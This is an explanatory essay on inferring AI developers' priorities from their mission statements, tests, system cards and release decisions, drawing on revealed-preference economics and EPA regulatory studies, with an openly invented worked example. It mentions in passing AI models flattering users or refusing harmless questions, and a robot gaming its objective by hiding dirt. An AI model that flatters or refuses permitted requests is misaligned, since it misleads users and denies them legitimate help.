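# Inferring an AI developer's operative values from its evaluations and release decisions

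## What are a developer's operative values, and where do they show?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains and releases AI models. Examples are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Each publishes an account of its purpose, usually a mission statement with principles and safety commitments. Each also makes many everyday decisions about testing, product design and launch dates, which are not always consistent with those statements. Regulators, customers, investors and the developer's own staff therefore have reason to study both.

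Suppose a new model does well on nearly every test before release, but the staff who tested how much it helps someone plan a cyberattack are worried by the result. They want another month, while management expects a rival to launch within the week. The developer has said for years that it wants its models to be safe and useful, and may well have meant it, but this week it cannot fully achieve both. It can ship the model, hold it back, ship it with some abilities blocked, or rerun the test in the hope of a better result, and each option puts one aim ahead of another.

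A developer's stated values are the aims it declares in its mission, charter, principles or public statements. Its operative values are the priorities that decide its choices when its aims conflict. The two may coincide, so distinguishing them doesn't imply hypocrisy. Easy decisions are poor evidence of operative values, because nearly any developer would fix a dangerous flaw if it could do so in an afternoon without giving anything up.

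### What choices can reveal

The idea of inferring priorities from conduct comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, because nobody can measure the satisfaction they get from it. A shopper who can afford either of two baskets of goods and takes the first has revealed a preference for it. Economists contrast such revealed preferences with stated preferences, which they collect by asking people.

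One choice is weak evidence about the next unless the chooser is consistent, so the theory requires that someone who picks A when B is available should not elsewhere pick B when A is available. A stricter version extends this to chains of choices, so someone who has picked A over B and B over C should not then pick C over A.

This condition can be used to test developers. Suppose a developer delays one model because of a worrying cyberattack result, then six months later releases another model with the same result, though it could have waited again. Its decisions may follow no stable ranking, or its priorities may have changed in between, which is not irrational. The two situations may also have differed, because by the second launch the developer had a filter that caught most of the dangerous requests. An observer has to rule out this last explanation before inferring either of the others.

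Some objections that economists have raised to the theory apply with more force here. An observer who sees a shopper leave with an orange does not know what else the shopper considered, and outsiders seldom learn which options a developer's managers considered. Amartya Sen and others have also called the theory circular, since a preference cannot explain a choice if "preference" means only "what was chosen". Choices depend on beliefs as well as values, so managers who release the model in the example may care a great deal about cyberattacks but think that the test gave a false alarm.

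A single decision rarely establishes much about a developer's operative values. A series of decisions under varying conditions can establish more, because observers can use it to estimate implicit weight, the relative importance of one aim against another that best explains the whole series. Statistical methods exist for this, but they need many decisions with known alternatives.

### What mission statements rule out

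Mission statements are the obvious place to look for a developer's values. The table lists one from each of five developers, with the date of its wording.

| Developer | Mission | Date of this wording | Earlier wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | 2018 Charter; repeated June 2026 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" (tax filings for 2022 and 2023) |
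| Anthropic | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity | October 2026 | Develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (2021) |
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | 2023 | Solve intelligence (DeepMind, before its merger with Google Brain) |
| Meta | Build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible | 2025 | Give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together (2017) |
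| xAI | Understand the true nature of the universe | July 2023, at its launch | None |

OpenAI has reworded its mission several times, and the history shows how easily an edit can mislead. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission every year to the US tax authority, the IRS. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the descriptions for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to help the world build safe AI, and to share its plans openly. It dropped the part about openness in 2018. In 2021 it said it would develop safe AI itself, rather than help the world do so. It added the word "safely" only in 2022. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, replaced the whole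 text with one sentence that mentions neither safety nor financial return.

Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who first noticed the deletion, read it as a sign of OpenAI's priorities. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he connected it with OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business focused on profit. OpenAI was under commercial pressure to restructure. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that $6.6 billion of new investment would have turned into debt if the company had not done so. OpenAI said it had changed the words "to serve the same goal".

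The deletion of "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks. The list of filings in Gioino's article shows the word only in 2022 and 2023, although Gioino wrote that it had been in every earlier filing. The filings before 2022 used the phrase "safe AI technology" instead. OpenAI had also already given the new sentence, without "safely", as its mission in its 2018 Charter. And in the same 2024 tax form, OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" when explaining why it had set up a safety committee. All this is compatible with lawyers making one document match another. Ebrahim's second argument, that a board is harder to hold to account for safety when its mission does not mention safety, is stronger. Willison likewise pointed out that the IRS can use the mission text to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. The edit may therefore have changed what outsiders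 can enforce, whether or not it reflects what managers want.

Anthropic's wording has changed less. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its founding documents. Willison (2026) compared the versions that Anthropic filed with the state of Delaware. The 2021 certificate referred to the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity, while every later version up to 2024 referred to humanity's long-term benefit.

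Old or new, these mission statements rule out almost nothing. In the example of the worrying test, one manager can argue for shipping because humanity benefits sooner, and another for waiting because it benefits more safely, without either contradicting any mission in the table. OpenAI's tax form for 2024 listed both the free release of o1-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, and the creation of a committee to oversee the safety of releases as achievements under one mission. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and president Greg Brockman gave human empowerment and control as their core belief, and used it to argue both for continuing to build AI and for capping how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Google has stretched a mission further still, taking a founding aim written for a search engine and describing AI as critical to it. That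 aim is to "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful".

A company's legal commitments can also leave its priorities unclear. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered shares to the public, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its public benefit purpose. It does not specify how much of one the company should give up for another. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" for staff, but the mission can be used to support either side of a decision, so the outcome depends on who interprets it. A trust of financially disinterested members can generally elect a majority of Anthropic's board, while a company of the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes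 on most other stockholder matters.

Stated values can also shift with the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share offer, the industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's judgement of tone, but if it is right, an outsider would rank the company's priorities differently after reading its values page than after reading its share offer.

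One clause of OpenAI's 2018 Charter is specific enough that an observer could in principle catch OpenAI breaking it, because it names a circumstance and an act. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, in which artificial general intelligence was no longer the central focus it had been in 2018 (Euronews, 2026). Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the new principles omit the promise to step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise still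 stands.

### How developers define safety in public

Developers also publish texts about safety that are much longer than their mission statements and might be expected to commit them to more. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) tested something close to this on 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen because their chatbots are widely used. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 relevant results, finishing collection by July 2025. The documents were 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research pages. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and relieves others of blame. Two of them developed and tested a shared list of codes on samples, and one then applied it to all the documents.

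The main finding is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but leave it vague who answers for harm after it happens. The companies asked for outside regulation but wanted it to be narrow. Anthropic described the regulation it wanted as "surgical", and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. All three also presented safety as a never-ending process. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and argued for releasing systems gradually and learning from their use.

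The argument for gradual release is reasonable, because people use products in ways that no test foresees, but it makes a developer's values harder to infer. If a developer achieves safety partly by releasing, then any release can count as a step towards safety, and the word "safety" no longer separates cautious launches from hasty ones. Some statements in the same documents are more useful. OpenAI said, for instance, that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and the public release. Evidence could contradict this claim about a decision and a delay.

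The study is limited as evidence because its readings are interpretive, a search engine's ranking shaped the sample, and the three companies may not represent the others. De and colleagues also examined only what developers write, and did not compare the documents with what the companies later did.

### The artifacts and the choices behind them

To make that comparison, an observer needs artifacts, the observable products of a developer's decisions. Each artifact below records a choice the developer could have made differently.

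- The test suite is the developer's collection of evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or risks. From it one can see which failures the developer thought worth the time and money to look for.
- A launch rule fixes which results can stop a release. Some evaluations are launch-blocking, and the developer merely records the others. The rule shows what the developer is prepared to lose a launch date over.
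- A system card is a document issued with a model that describes its uses, test results, risks and safeguards, and the product around it. Here the choice is what to show outsiders and what to leave out.
- In a safety framework the developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework records what the developer was willing to promise before it knew the cost.
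- Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how models should act. They contain rankings, for example of a user's wishes against the safety of other people.
- A refusal policy consists of the rules, training and filters that decide which requests a model declines. Any such policy strikes a balance between turning away harmless users and helping harmful ones.
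- Defaults are the settings that users get without choosing. OpenAI, for example, tells business customers that it does not train on their organisation's data by default. Many users never change a setting, so the developer's choice becomes theirs.
- Release terms cover the date, the price, who gets access and whether anyone can download the model. They show how the developer weighs reach and revenue against control.

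Some of these artifacts are much easier than others to polish for an audience, so they do not all deserve the same trust. Third-party evaluations, which are tests run by outsiders, are not a developer's artifacts, but the developer's decisions about whether and how early to give the testers access are.

The documents on this list are fairly recent. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as short descriptions of a model in a standard format, with sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". System cards cover the whole product, not just the model. Meta published one for Instagram's feed ranking in 2022, and OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

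The contents of model cards hint at developers' priorities. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) draws 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines and other material, and checks ten published model cards against them. All ten described the quality of the model's data, training or test results. None described how the developer protected the model against outside attack or protected the privacy of people in the data. Overall, the cards emphasized capability and reliability and neglected fairness and user autonomy.

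The omissions are weak evidence that the developers did not care about privacy. The researchers suspect that the template was to blame, because it introduced ethics as a vague heading at the end of the document, and a developer filling in a form tends to answer only the questions on it. The ten cards also describe models that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, and are far shorter than the system cards of the largest chatbots. An omission is better evidence of a developer's priorities when the developer designed the document and already had the missing information.

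### Intention, procedure and behaviour

People who argue about a developer's values often confuse what the developer intends, what its procedures reward, and what its models do. De and colleagues reproduce an example from Google that shows the difference. The maker of a cleaning robot wants a clean room but gives the robot the objective of removing visible dirt as fast as possible, so the robot hides the dirt under the carpet. Neither the maker's intention nor the robot's behavior is enough to infer the other.

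Companies can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the head of a developer sincerely wants safe models but promotes managers for launching on time. Every manager then has a reason to read a borderline test result as a pass. The company ends up choosing speed over safety in most close cases, although nobody decided that it should. Speed is the operative value under the definition above, because it is the priority that determines what the company does. Interviews with the head of the company would not reveal this, but the promotion criteria and the record of close cases might.

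A model's behaviour is less direct evidence of its developer's values than the developer's own decisions are. Training methods are imperfect, so a model may flatter its users or refuse harmless questions even though nobody who built it wanted that. At release, such a fault may reflect only a gap in technique or testing. It becomes evidence about the developer's priorities once the developer knows of it and has a workable remedy, because leaving it in place is then a choice.

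## How can priorities be calculated from decisions?

Economists studying traffic developed a method for estimating implicit weights. In 1971 Daniel McFadden proposed forecasting travel from individuals' choices among ways to make a trip, using the time and cost of each. He soon applied the same idea to an organisation. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976), which followed a 1975 paper on the theory, examines how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. McFadden looked for a rule that would reproduce the choices, so that the division behaved as if it were following the rule. He tested which kind of cost-benefit calculation the division used, how it valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors affected the routes.

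The rule describes a highways department's operative values in the sense that the department acts as if it followed the rule. Its engineers, accountants and political appointees want different things, and perhaps none of them would recognise the rule.

### The model

The simplest version covers a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release an AI model now. The observer supposes that the organisation says yes when

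*a* × benefits − *b* × costs + *u* > 0

Here *a* and *b* are the weights the observer wants to find. The term *u* stands for every influence on the decision that the observer did not measure, such as a manager's hunch or a call from a large customer. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on McFadden's work, psychologists had treated choice itself as partly random, whereas McFadden assumed that people choose for definite reasons and used randomness to represent what the analyst does not know.

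Because *u* is unknown, the model gives only the probability of a yes. The observer assumes some bell-shaped distribution for *u*, and a computer then searches for the weights that make the actual decisions as probable as possible. With several options, the organisation picks the one with the highest total. Under one convenient assumption about the unmeasured terms, the probability of choosing option *i* is

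P(*i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(*v*) over all the options

where *v* is an option's weighted benefits minus its weighted costs. Economists call this the logit model.

Doubling *a*, *b* and the typical size of *u* leaves every prediction unchanged. From the data, an analyst can therefore estimate a ratio, which is how much of one thing the organisation gives up to get another, but not how much it cares about harm in absolute terms.

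The logit model also implies that adding an option never changes the odds between the existing ones, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer is equally likely to wait or to release a model with a safety filter. If the analyst lists a second, nearly identical filter as a separate option, the logit model will predict a release two times in three instead of one in two. McFadden and others built versions that group similar options together, but the analyst still has to know what the options were.

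### What the EPA paid to prevent a cancer case

Cropper, Evans and colleagues applied this approach to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (1992). The law required the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its economic benefits for each crop. When the agency suspected a danger, it published an analysis and a proposed decision, invited public comments, and then made its final decision.

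The researchers collected the EPA's reviews, completed between 1975 and 1989, of food-crop pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. There were 19 such pesticides, but farmers used most of them on several crops, which gave 245 separate decisions. The EPA banned 96 of these uses and let 149 continue, mostly with restrictions such as requiring protective clothing.

For each decision, the researchers recorded the EPA's estimates of lifetime cancer risk to the people who spray the pesticide, the workers who mix and load it, and the consumers who eat traces of it. They noted whether the pesticide harmed reproduction or marine life, and how much growers would lose in the first year of a ban. They also recorded whether environmental groups, growers' organisations or academics had commented. A final variable marked the years when Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee with a reputation for being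 unsympathetic to environmentalists, ran the agency.

Some of the EPA's estimates were wrong. For instance, the agency assumed that whatever replaced a banned pesticide would carry no risk. Cropper and colleagues used the estimates anyway, because they were the figures the decision-makers had. Also, only 129 of the 245 decisions had an estimate of applicators' risk, so the weight on that risk applies only to those decisions. Three decisions had no information on comments, which left 242 for the main analysis.

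The EPA weighed risks against benefits. It was more likely to ban a pesticide use when the risk to applicators was higher, and less likely when growers would lose more money from a ban. With everything else at typical values, each additional $1 million in growers' losses lowered the probability of a ban by about one percentage point.

Comments from environmental groups also made a ban much more likely, while those from growers and academics made it less likely. The researchers inferred that most of the academics were writing on behalf of growers or manufacturers. Environmental groups had about twice the effect of growers, although growers and academics together outweighed them. These effects partly reflect real risks and benefits rather than political pressure, because environmental groups commented more often when a pesticide threatened marine life, and growers when they had more at stake.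 Burford's tenure had no clear direct effect on the decisions, but no environmental group commented on any of them while she was in charge.

Dividing the weight on cancer risk by the weight on growers' losses gives the dollar value that the EPA put on preventing a cancer case. In the fullest version of the model, the weight on applicators' risk was 0.00067 for each cancer case per million people exposed over a working life. Cropper and colleagues assumed 10,000 applicators and a working life of 35 years, so the weight for each case avoided per year was about 2.35. The weight on growers' losses was 0.066 per million dollars. Dividing 2.35 by 0.066 gives about 35.5, so the EPA acted as if preventing one cancer case among applicators was worth about $35 million, in 1986 dollars. The same calculation for consumers gives only $60,000.

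Neither price is precise. The standard error on the $35 million is about $20 million, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that there were 10,000 applicators. The researchers wrote that the real number might range from a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 1,000 applicators, the price would be ten times as high. They suggested that the EPA might value applicators more than consumers because each applicator faced a much larger risk and because applicators were an identifiable group, while the consumers were more than 200 million anonymous people.

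The same data can test whether an organisation weighs risks against benefits at all. Some analysts believed that the EPA followed "bright lines", always acting above a certain level of risk and never acting below another, whatever the cost. A safety framework that forbids release above some level of danger sets a similar line. Cropper and colleagues found that adding such lines did not explain the decisions significantly better than weighing alone. The EPA had even banned some uses of the fungicide captan at very low risk, presumably because the benefits were negligible. A later reanalysis of the same decisions made the result look less secure, because the bright-line model only narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, with a test statistic of 7.80 against a required 7.82.

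### When the weights reflect the law

*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) presents that reanalysis and also studies two other groups of EPA decisions. One group concerned 39 products containing asbestos, under a law that required the agency to balance costs and benefits. The other concerned 40 sources of cancer-causing air pollutants, such as benzene from chemical plants. For these, the Clean Air Act required the EPA to protect health with "an ample margin of safety" and, as the courts read it, did not let costs limit that protection.

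| Decisions | Did the law allow weighing of costs? | Implied value of one cancer case avoided (1989 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos products | Required it | $49 million |
| Pesticides (applicators) | Required it | $52 million |
| Air pollutants, before a 1987 court ruling | No, but the EPA did it anyway | About $15 million |
| Air pollutants, after the ruling | Only once the risk was acceptable | About $194 million |

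The wording of the law did not predict the EPA's conduct very well. The agency weighed costs even under the statute that excluded them, and it put a lower dollar value on preventing a cancer case there than under the statutes that required balancing costs against benefits. In 1987, in a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had been wrong to do this and could consider costs only after bringing the risk down to an acceptable level.

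The implied value then rose about thirteenfold, but not for all decisions. Van Houtven and Cropper split the later decisions by the risk to the most exposed person, usually someone living next to the plant. Where that risk was below 1 in 10,000, the EPA continued to value a cancer case at about $15 million. Above that level, costs no longer had any detectable influence on its decisions. The researchers also looked for signs that the change had begun in the years just before the ruling and found none.

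The better explanation for the change in the EPA's decisions is that a court had narrowed what officials were allowed to do. An observer who had only the decisions might have concluded instead that the officials had come to care far more about cancer. Weights estimated from an AI developer's releases could likewise reflect the demands of a regulator, an insurer or a large investor. They would still describe how the developer currently behaves, but they would poorly predict what it would do if the outside pressure disappeared.

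### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has made seven decisions about whether to release a model now or wait three months for more safety work. For each decision, an observer knows how much revenue an immediate release would add and how much the developer estimated it would raise the probability of a serious cyberattack.

| Model | Revenue gained by releasing now | Added probability of a serious attack | Revenue per percentage point of risk | Decision |
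| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $40 million | 1% | $40 million | Released |
| B | $90 million | 3% | $30 million | Released |
| C | $50 million | 2% | $25 million | Released |
| D | $60 million | 4% | $15 million | Waited |
| E | $20 million | 2% | $10 million | Waited |
| F | $30 million | 5% | $6 million | Waited |
| G | $28 million | 2% | $14 million | Released |

For Models A to F, the developer released a model when it earned at least $25 million for each percentage point of added risk, and held it back when it would have earned $15 million or less. The minimum it accepts per point must therefore lie between those amounts. Model G doesn't fit this pattern, because the developer released it for $14 million a point after holding back Model D at $15 million. That decision may have depended on something unmeasured, such as a promise to a customer.

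A logit model fitted to all seven decisions gives a price of about $16 million per percentage point of attack risk. The developer therefore acts as if a serious attack would cost it about $1.6 billion. The 95% range is wide, from roughly $9 million to $28 million a point. One unusual release pulled the estimate almost to the bottom of the range that the other six decisions allowed.

The EPA's record contains real cases like Model G. The EPA banned asbestos in automatic transmission parts at a cost of $500 million per cancer case avoided, but allowed asbestos packing, where a ban would have cost $43 million per case. The transmission ban cost only $200,000 in total, so it was a minor decision. As Van Houtven and Cropper pointed out, a critic could use that one decision to make the whole asbestos policy look absurd. The threshold estimated from all the decisions describes the policy more fairly.

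### The same decisions from different beliefs

The estimate of $1.6 billion assumes that the managers believed the probabilities in the table. If they privately thought every risk was ten times as high, so that Model A carried a 10% chance of an attack, the same seven decisions would be consistent with counting an attack as a loss of only $160 million.

Xenon is the developer that believes the table, and Yarrow is the more pessimistic one. Xenon gives harm a weight of 10 and a probability of 1%, while Yarrow gives it a weight of 1 and a probability of 10%. Multiplying weight by probability gives both an expected harm of 0.1, so they behave identically, although Xenon cares ten times as much about an attack. Changing the revenue at stake would never reveal this difference, because both would respond in the same way.

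Constraints cause a similar problem. If the developer's only reason for holding back Model D was a shortage of computing power, the developer will look more careful than it is.

Economists who study ordinary people face the same problem. A teenager who leaves school early may not care much about future income, or may think that more schooling would hardly raise it. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that data on choices alone are not enough to study such decisions.

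An organisation's official figures are better than an outsider's guesses, but the people in charge may not believe them. The EPA's price of $60,000 for a consumer's cancer case may be an example. The agency's estimates implied that eating macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancer cases a year, but this assumed that residues stayed on the nuts at the legal maximum. Most of the residue disappears before anyone eats the nuts. Officials who knew this may have ignored the estimate while still caring a good deal about consumers.

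Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with the problem by measuring beliefs separately. They studied how AI models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, made four kinds of medical diagnosis. For each patient, they asked a model how probable the illness was. In a separate request, they asked it to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They could then use both answers to estimate how the model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm.

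They then asked the models to state these weights directly, but the answers described the models' decisions poorly. For GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, the stated weights matched 24% of its decisions, while the weights estimated from its choices matched 82%. The comparison favours the estimated weights because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Still, the stated weights did worse for every model tested.

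Another result suggests that even one chooser's weights may not be stable. When Yamin and colleagues included an explicit probability in the request, the models deferred less often, and their implied weights changed. These numbers don't measure companies' priorities, but the same design would work well for a company if someone recorded what its managers believed before they decided.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

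Besides holding mistaken beliefs, a developer can misread a test, copy a rival without much thought, or overlook a risk that is nobody's job. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious a problem such errors are, in principle, for inferring preferences. The paper is about machines that try to work out what people want by watching them, but its proof applies to any agent that makes choices.

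One approach divides an agent into a goal and a planner. The goal assigns a value to each possible action in each situation. The planner turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the goal and the planner from it.

Their first theorem is that any goal is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, since one can always imagine a planner that ignores the goal and produces the observed behaviour. More data will not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

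A natural reply is that observers should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists generally do. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, some worthless explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the developer in the table, they would run as follows:

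- The developer has no goal at all and just happens to make these decisions.
- Its only goal is to make exactly these decisions, and it succeeds.
- Its only goal is to avoid making these decisions, and it fails every time.

Each of these needs little more than a list of what the developer does, which every explanation has to contain. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to describe which mistakes the developer tends to make and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally but do not prove it.

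For any reasonable programming language, simplicity provably cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose a sensible program models a developer as wanting to avoid attacks and planning competently. If we reverse the goal and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it receives, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. By this standard, a developer that wants attacks and is perfectly bad at causing them is about as good an explanation as one that wants to prevent them.

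In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call makes sense under either goal, even though the goals are opposites.

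### What narrows the possibilities

People already assume that companies prefer more revenue to less, do not want disasters, and roughly understand their own tests, so nobody seriously believes that an AI developer wants cyberattacks and keeps failing to cause them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone, since people often agree when judging one another's motives. Their result still allows inference, but it means that an observer should state the assumptions openly so that others can dispute them.

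These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but don't distinguish Xenon from Yarrow. A record of what each believed before deciding would tell them apart. Without one, the observer has to wait until something changes what the two believe.

For example, releasing Model C immediately would earn $50 million. Xenon puts the added risk at 2% and Yarrow at 20%, so each expects $32 million of harm, and both release. Now suppose that, just before the launch, outside testers publish a study that convinces both developers that the added risk is 8%. Xenon's expected harm rises to $128 million, so it waits. Yarrow's falls to about $13 million, so it releases the model with even less hesitation. Their decisions now differ because of a difference in values that no earlier decision had revealed.

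For this reason, repeated choices under changed conditions are useful if the observer knows what changed. The 1987 court ruling made a similar comparison possible for the EPA, because it changed the legal limits while the agency kept making the same kind of decision. The comparison also depends on the assumption that nothing else important about the agency changed at the same time.

An observer can also use the estimated weights to predict future decisions. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that, before San Francisco's BART railway opened, his team used people's earlier travel choices to predict that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the true figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that his team's forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how much they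 would still use buses. An accurate prediction is good evidence for a set of weights, but errors can offset one another.

### What AI developers' records lack

The EPA made hundreds of similar decisions under a fixed procedure, but a developer releases perhaps a handful of major models a year. The technology, the competition and the tests may all change between launches. If seven decisions with perfect information leave a range from $9 million to $28 million, a few decisions with poor information will not support a numerical estimate.

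Outsiders also tend to see releases but not delays. Without the three delayed models, the invented table contains only A, B, C and G. These four releases suggest that the developer's price for a point of risk is at most about $14 million, but they set no minimum, because a developer that cared nothing about cyberattacks would also have released all four. Public evidence of what a developer held back, and of which options it rejected, is therefore especially valuable. For air pollutants, the EPA published the cost and the expected number of cancer cases for every option it considered, including those it rejected.

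Most of the figures needed for the calculation are unpublished. A system card may report what percentage of hacking exercises a model solved, but to estimate the probability of a serious attack from that, an outsider has to make assumptions that the developer's managers may not share. Forecasts of the revenue from a particular launch are usually confidential. The EPA had to publish its reasoning, whereas a developer has more freedom to choose what to disclose and knows that critics and customers will read it. Even the EPA's record had gaps, because until 1985 the agency did not have to disclose its meetings with interested parties during a review.

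An observer can sometimes set limits on a weight from a single decision. In 1989 the EPA regulated benzene from plants that process the by-products of making coke, a fuel for steelmaking. Without controls, there would have been two cancer cases a year. The agency chose controls that cost $19 million a year and cut this to 0.05 cases, or about $10 million for each case avoided. It rejected stricter controls that would have cost another $7 million a year and cut cases to 0.03, or about $357 million for each further case avoided. If the EPA was weighing costs against cancer cases at all, it valued avoiding a case at between $10 million and $357 million. To do the same for the release of an AI model, an outsider would need to know one option that the developer rejected, roughly what it would have cost, and how much risk the developer believed it would have removed.

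## What do the tests a developer runs and publishes show?

Most of the figures an outsider would need to calculate a developer's priorities are secret, but many of its test results are public. The developer's choice of tests can reflect its own worries or those of its customers and regulators.

### Four levels of commitment

A developer can run a test privately, publish the result, repeat the test for every new model, or let a bad result stop a launch. Each step commits the developer to more than the one before.

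Running a test costs money, but it shows only that someone at the developer wanted to know the answer. Managers can ignore the result, and outsiders may never hear of it. Outsiders do sometimes learn that a test was missing. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

Publishing a result gives critics and rivals something to use against the developer, but the developer sees the result first and can withhold a bad one. Suppose it runs five independent tests of fairness, and its model has an even chance of looking good on each. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%. If the developer publishes only that one, readers learn that it wants to look fair, but they learn almost nothing about whether the model is fair.

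A developer that repeats a test for every model gives up most of this freedom, because readers notice when a familiar result disappears. However, it can still change the test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it added a note to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. An appendix gives Astra's results on the new versions. Revising tests is reasonable because old ones become too easy, but readers can compare two models only if the developer runs both on the same version.

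A test that can block a launch puts revenue at stake, so it can be a costly signal, which is an act that is evidence of a quality because it would be too expensive for an actor without that quality. A developer that didn't care about biological weapons would have little reason to let a biology test delay a product, unless a law or a customer required it. But a commitment to block a launch over a failed test costs nothing until a model comes close to failing, and it costs little even then if the managers who want to launch also decide what counts as a failure.

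### What developers publish about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied the second of these levels, publication, on a large scale. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

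Between July and October 2025, researchers collected 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties.

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. The score measures only detail, so a developer could get a 3 for a thorough account of a terrible result or a badly designed test.

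Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, with a gap in all seven subjects. However, the gap overstates the difference in thoroughness, because developers score 0 for any subject they skip, while subjects that outsiders skip don't count toward the third-party average.

The counts that Reuel and colleagues give allow a rough correction for blank entries. In the reports issued with models, developers left 67% of the entries blank and averaged about 0.56 across all entries. (The published figure of 0.77 is higher, apparently because it includes what developers reported later.) Developers therefore averaged about 0.56 ÷ 0.33, or 1.7, on the entries they filled in. So roughly half of the gap between developers and third parties comes from subjects the developers didn't report on, and the other half from a lack of detail on the subjects they did.

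Developers covered sensitive content most consistently. They covered labour conditions least consistently, in 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%).

To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people who had directly developed, evaluated or governed models at for-profit and nonprofit organisations. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it already appears in their models of corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance do less damage to a reputation. A third gave a more innocent reason, that people know more about measuring sensitive content than about measuring the other subjects.

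These interviews are the study's most direct evidence of motive, but there were only ten, mostly with people in Europe and North America. Because they are anonymous, nobody can use them to judge a particular developer.

### Tests that are hard to build and tests that developers drop

Reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply. The four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on the subject, while the eleven from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Over the same period, the average for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third.

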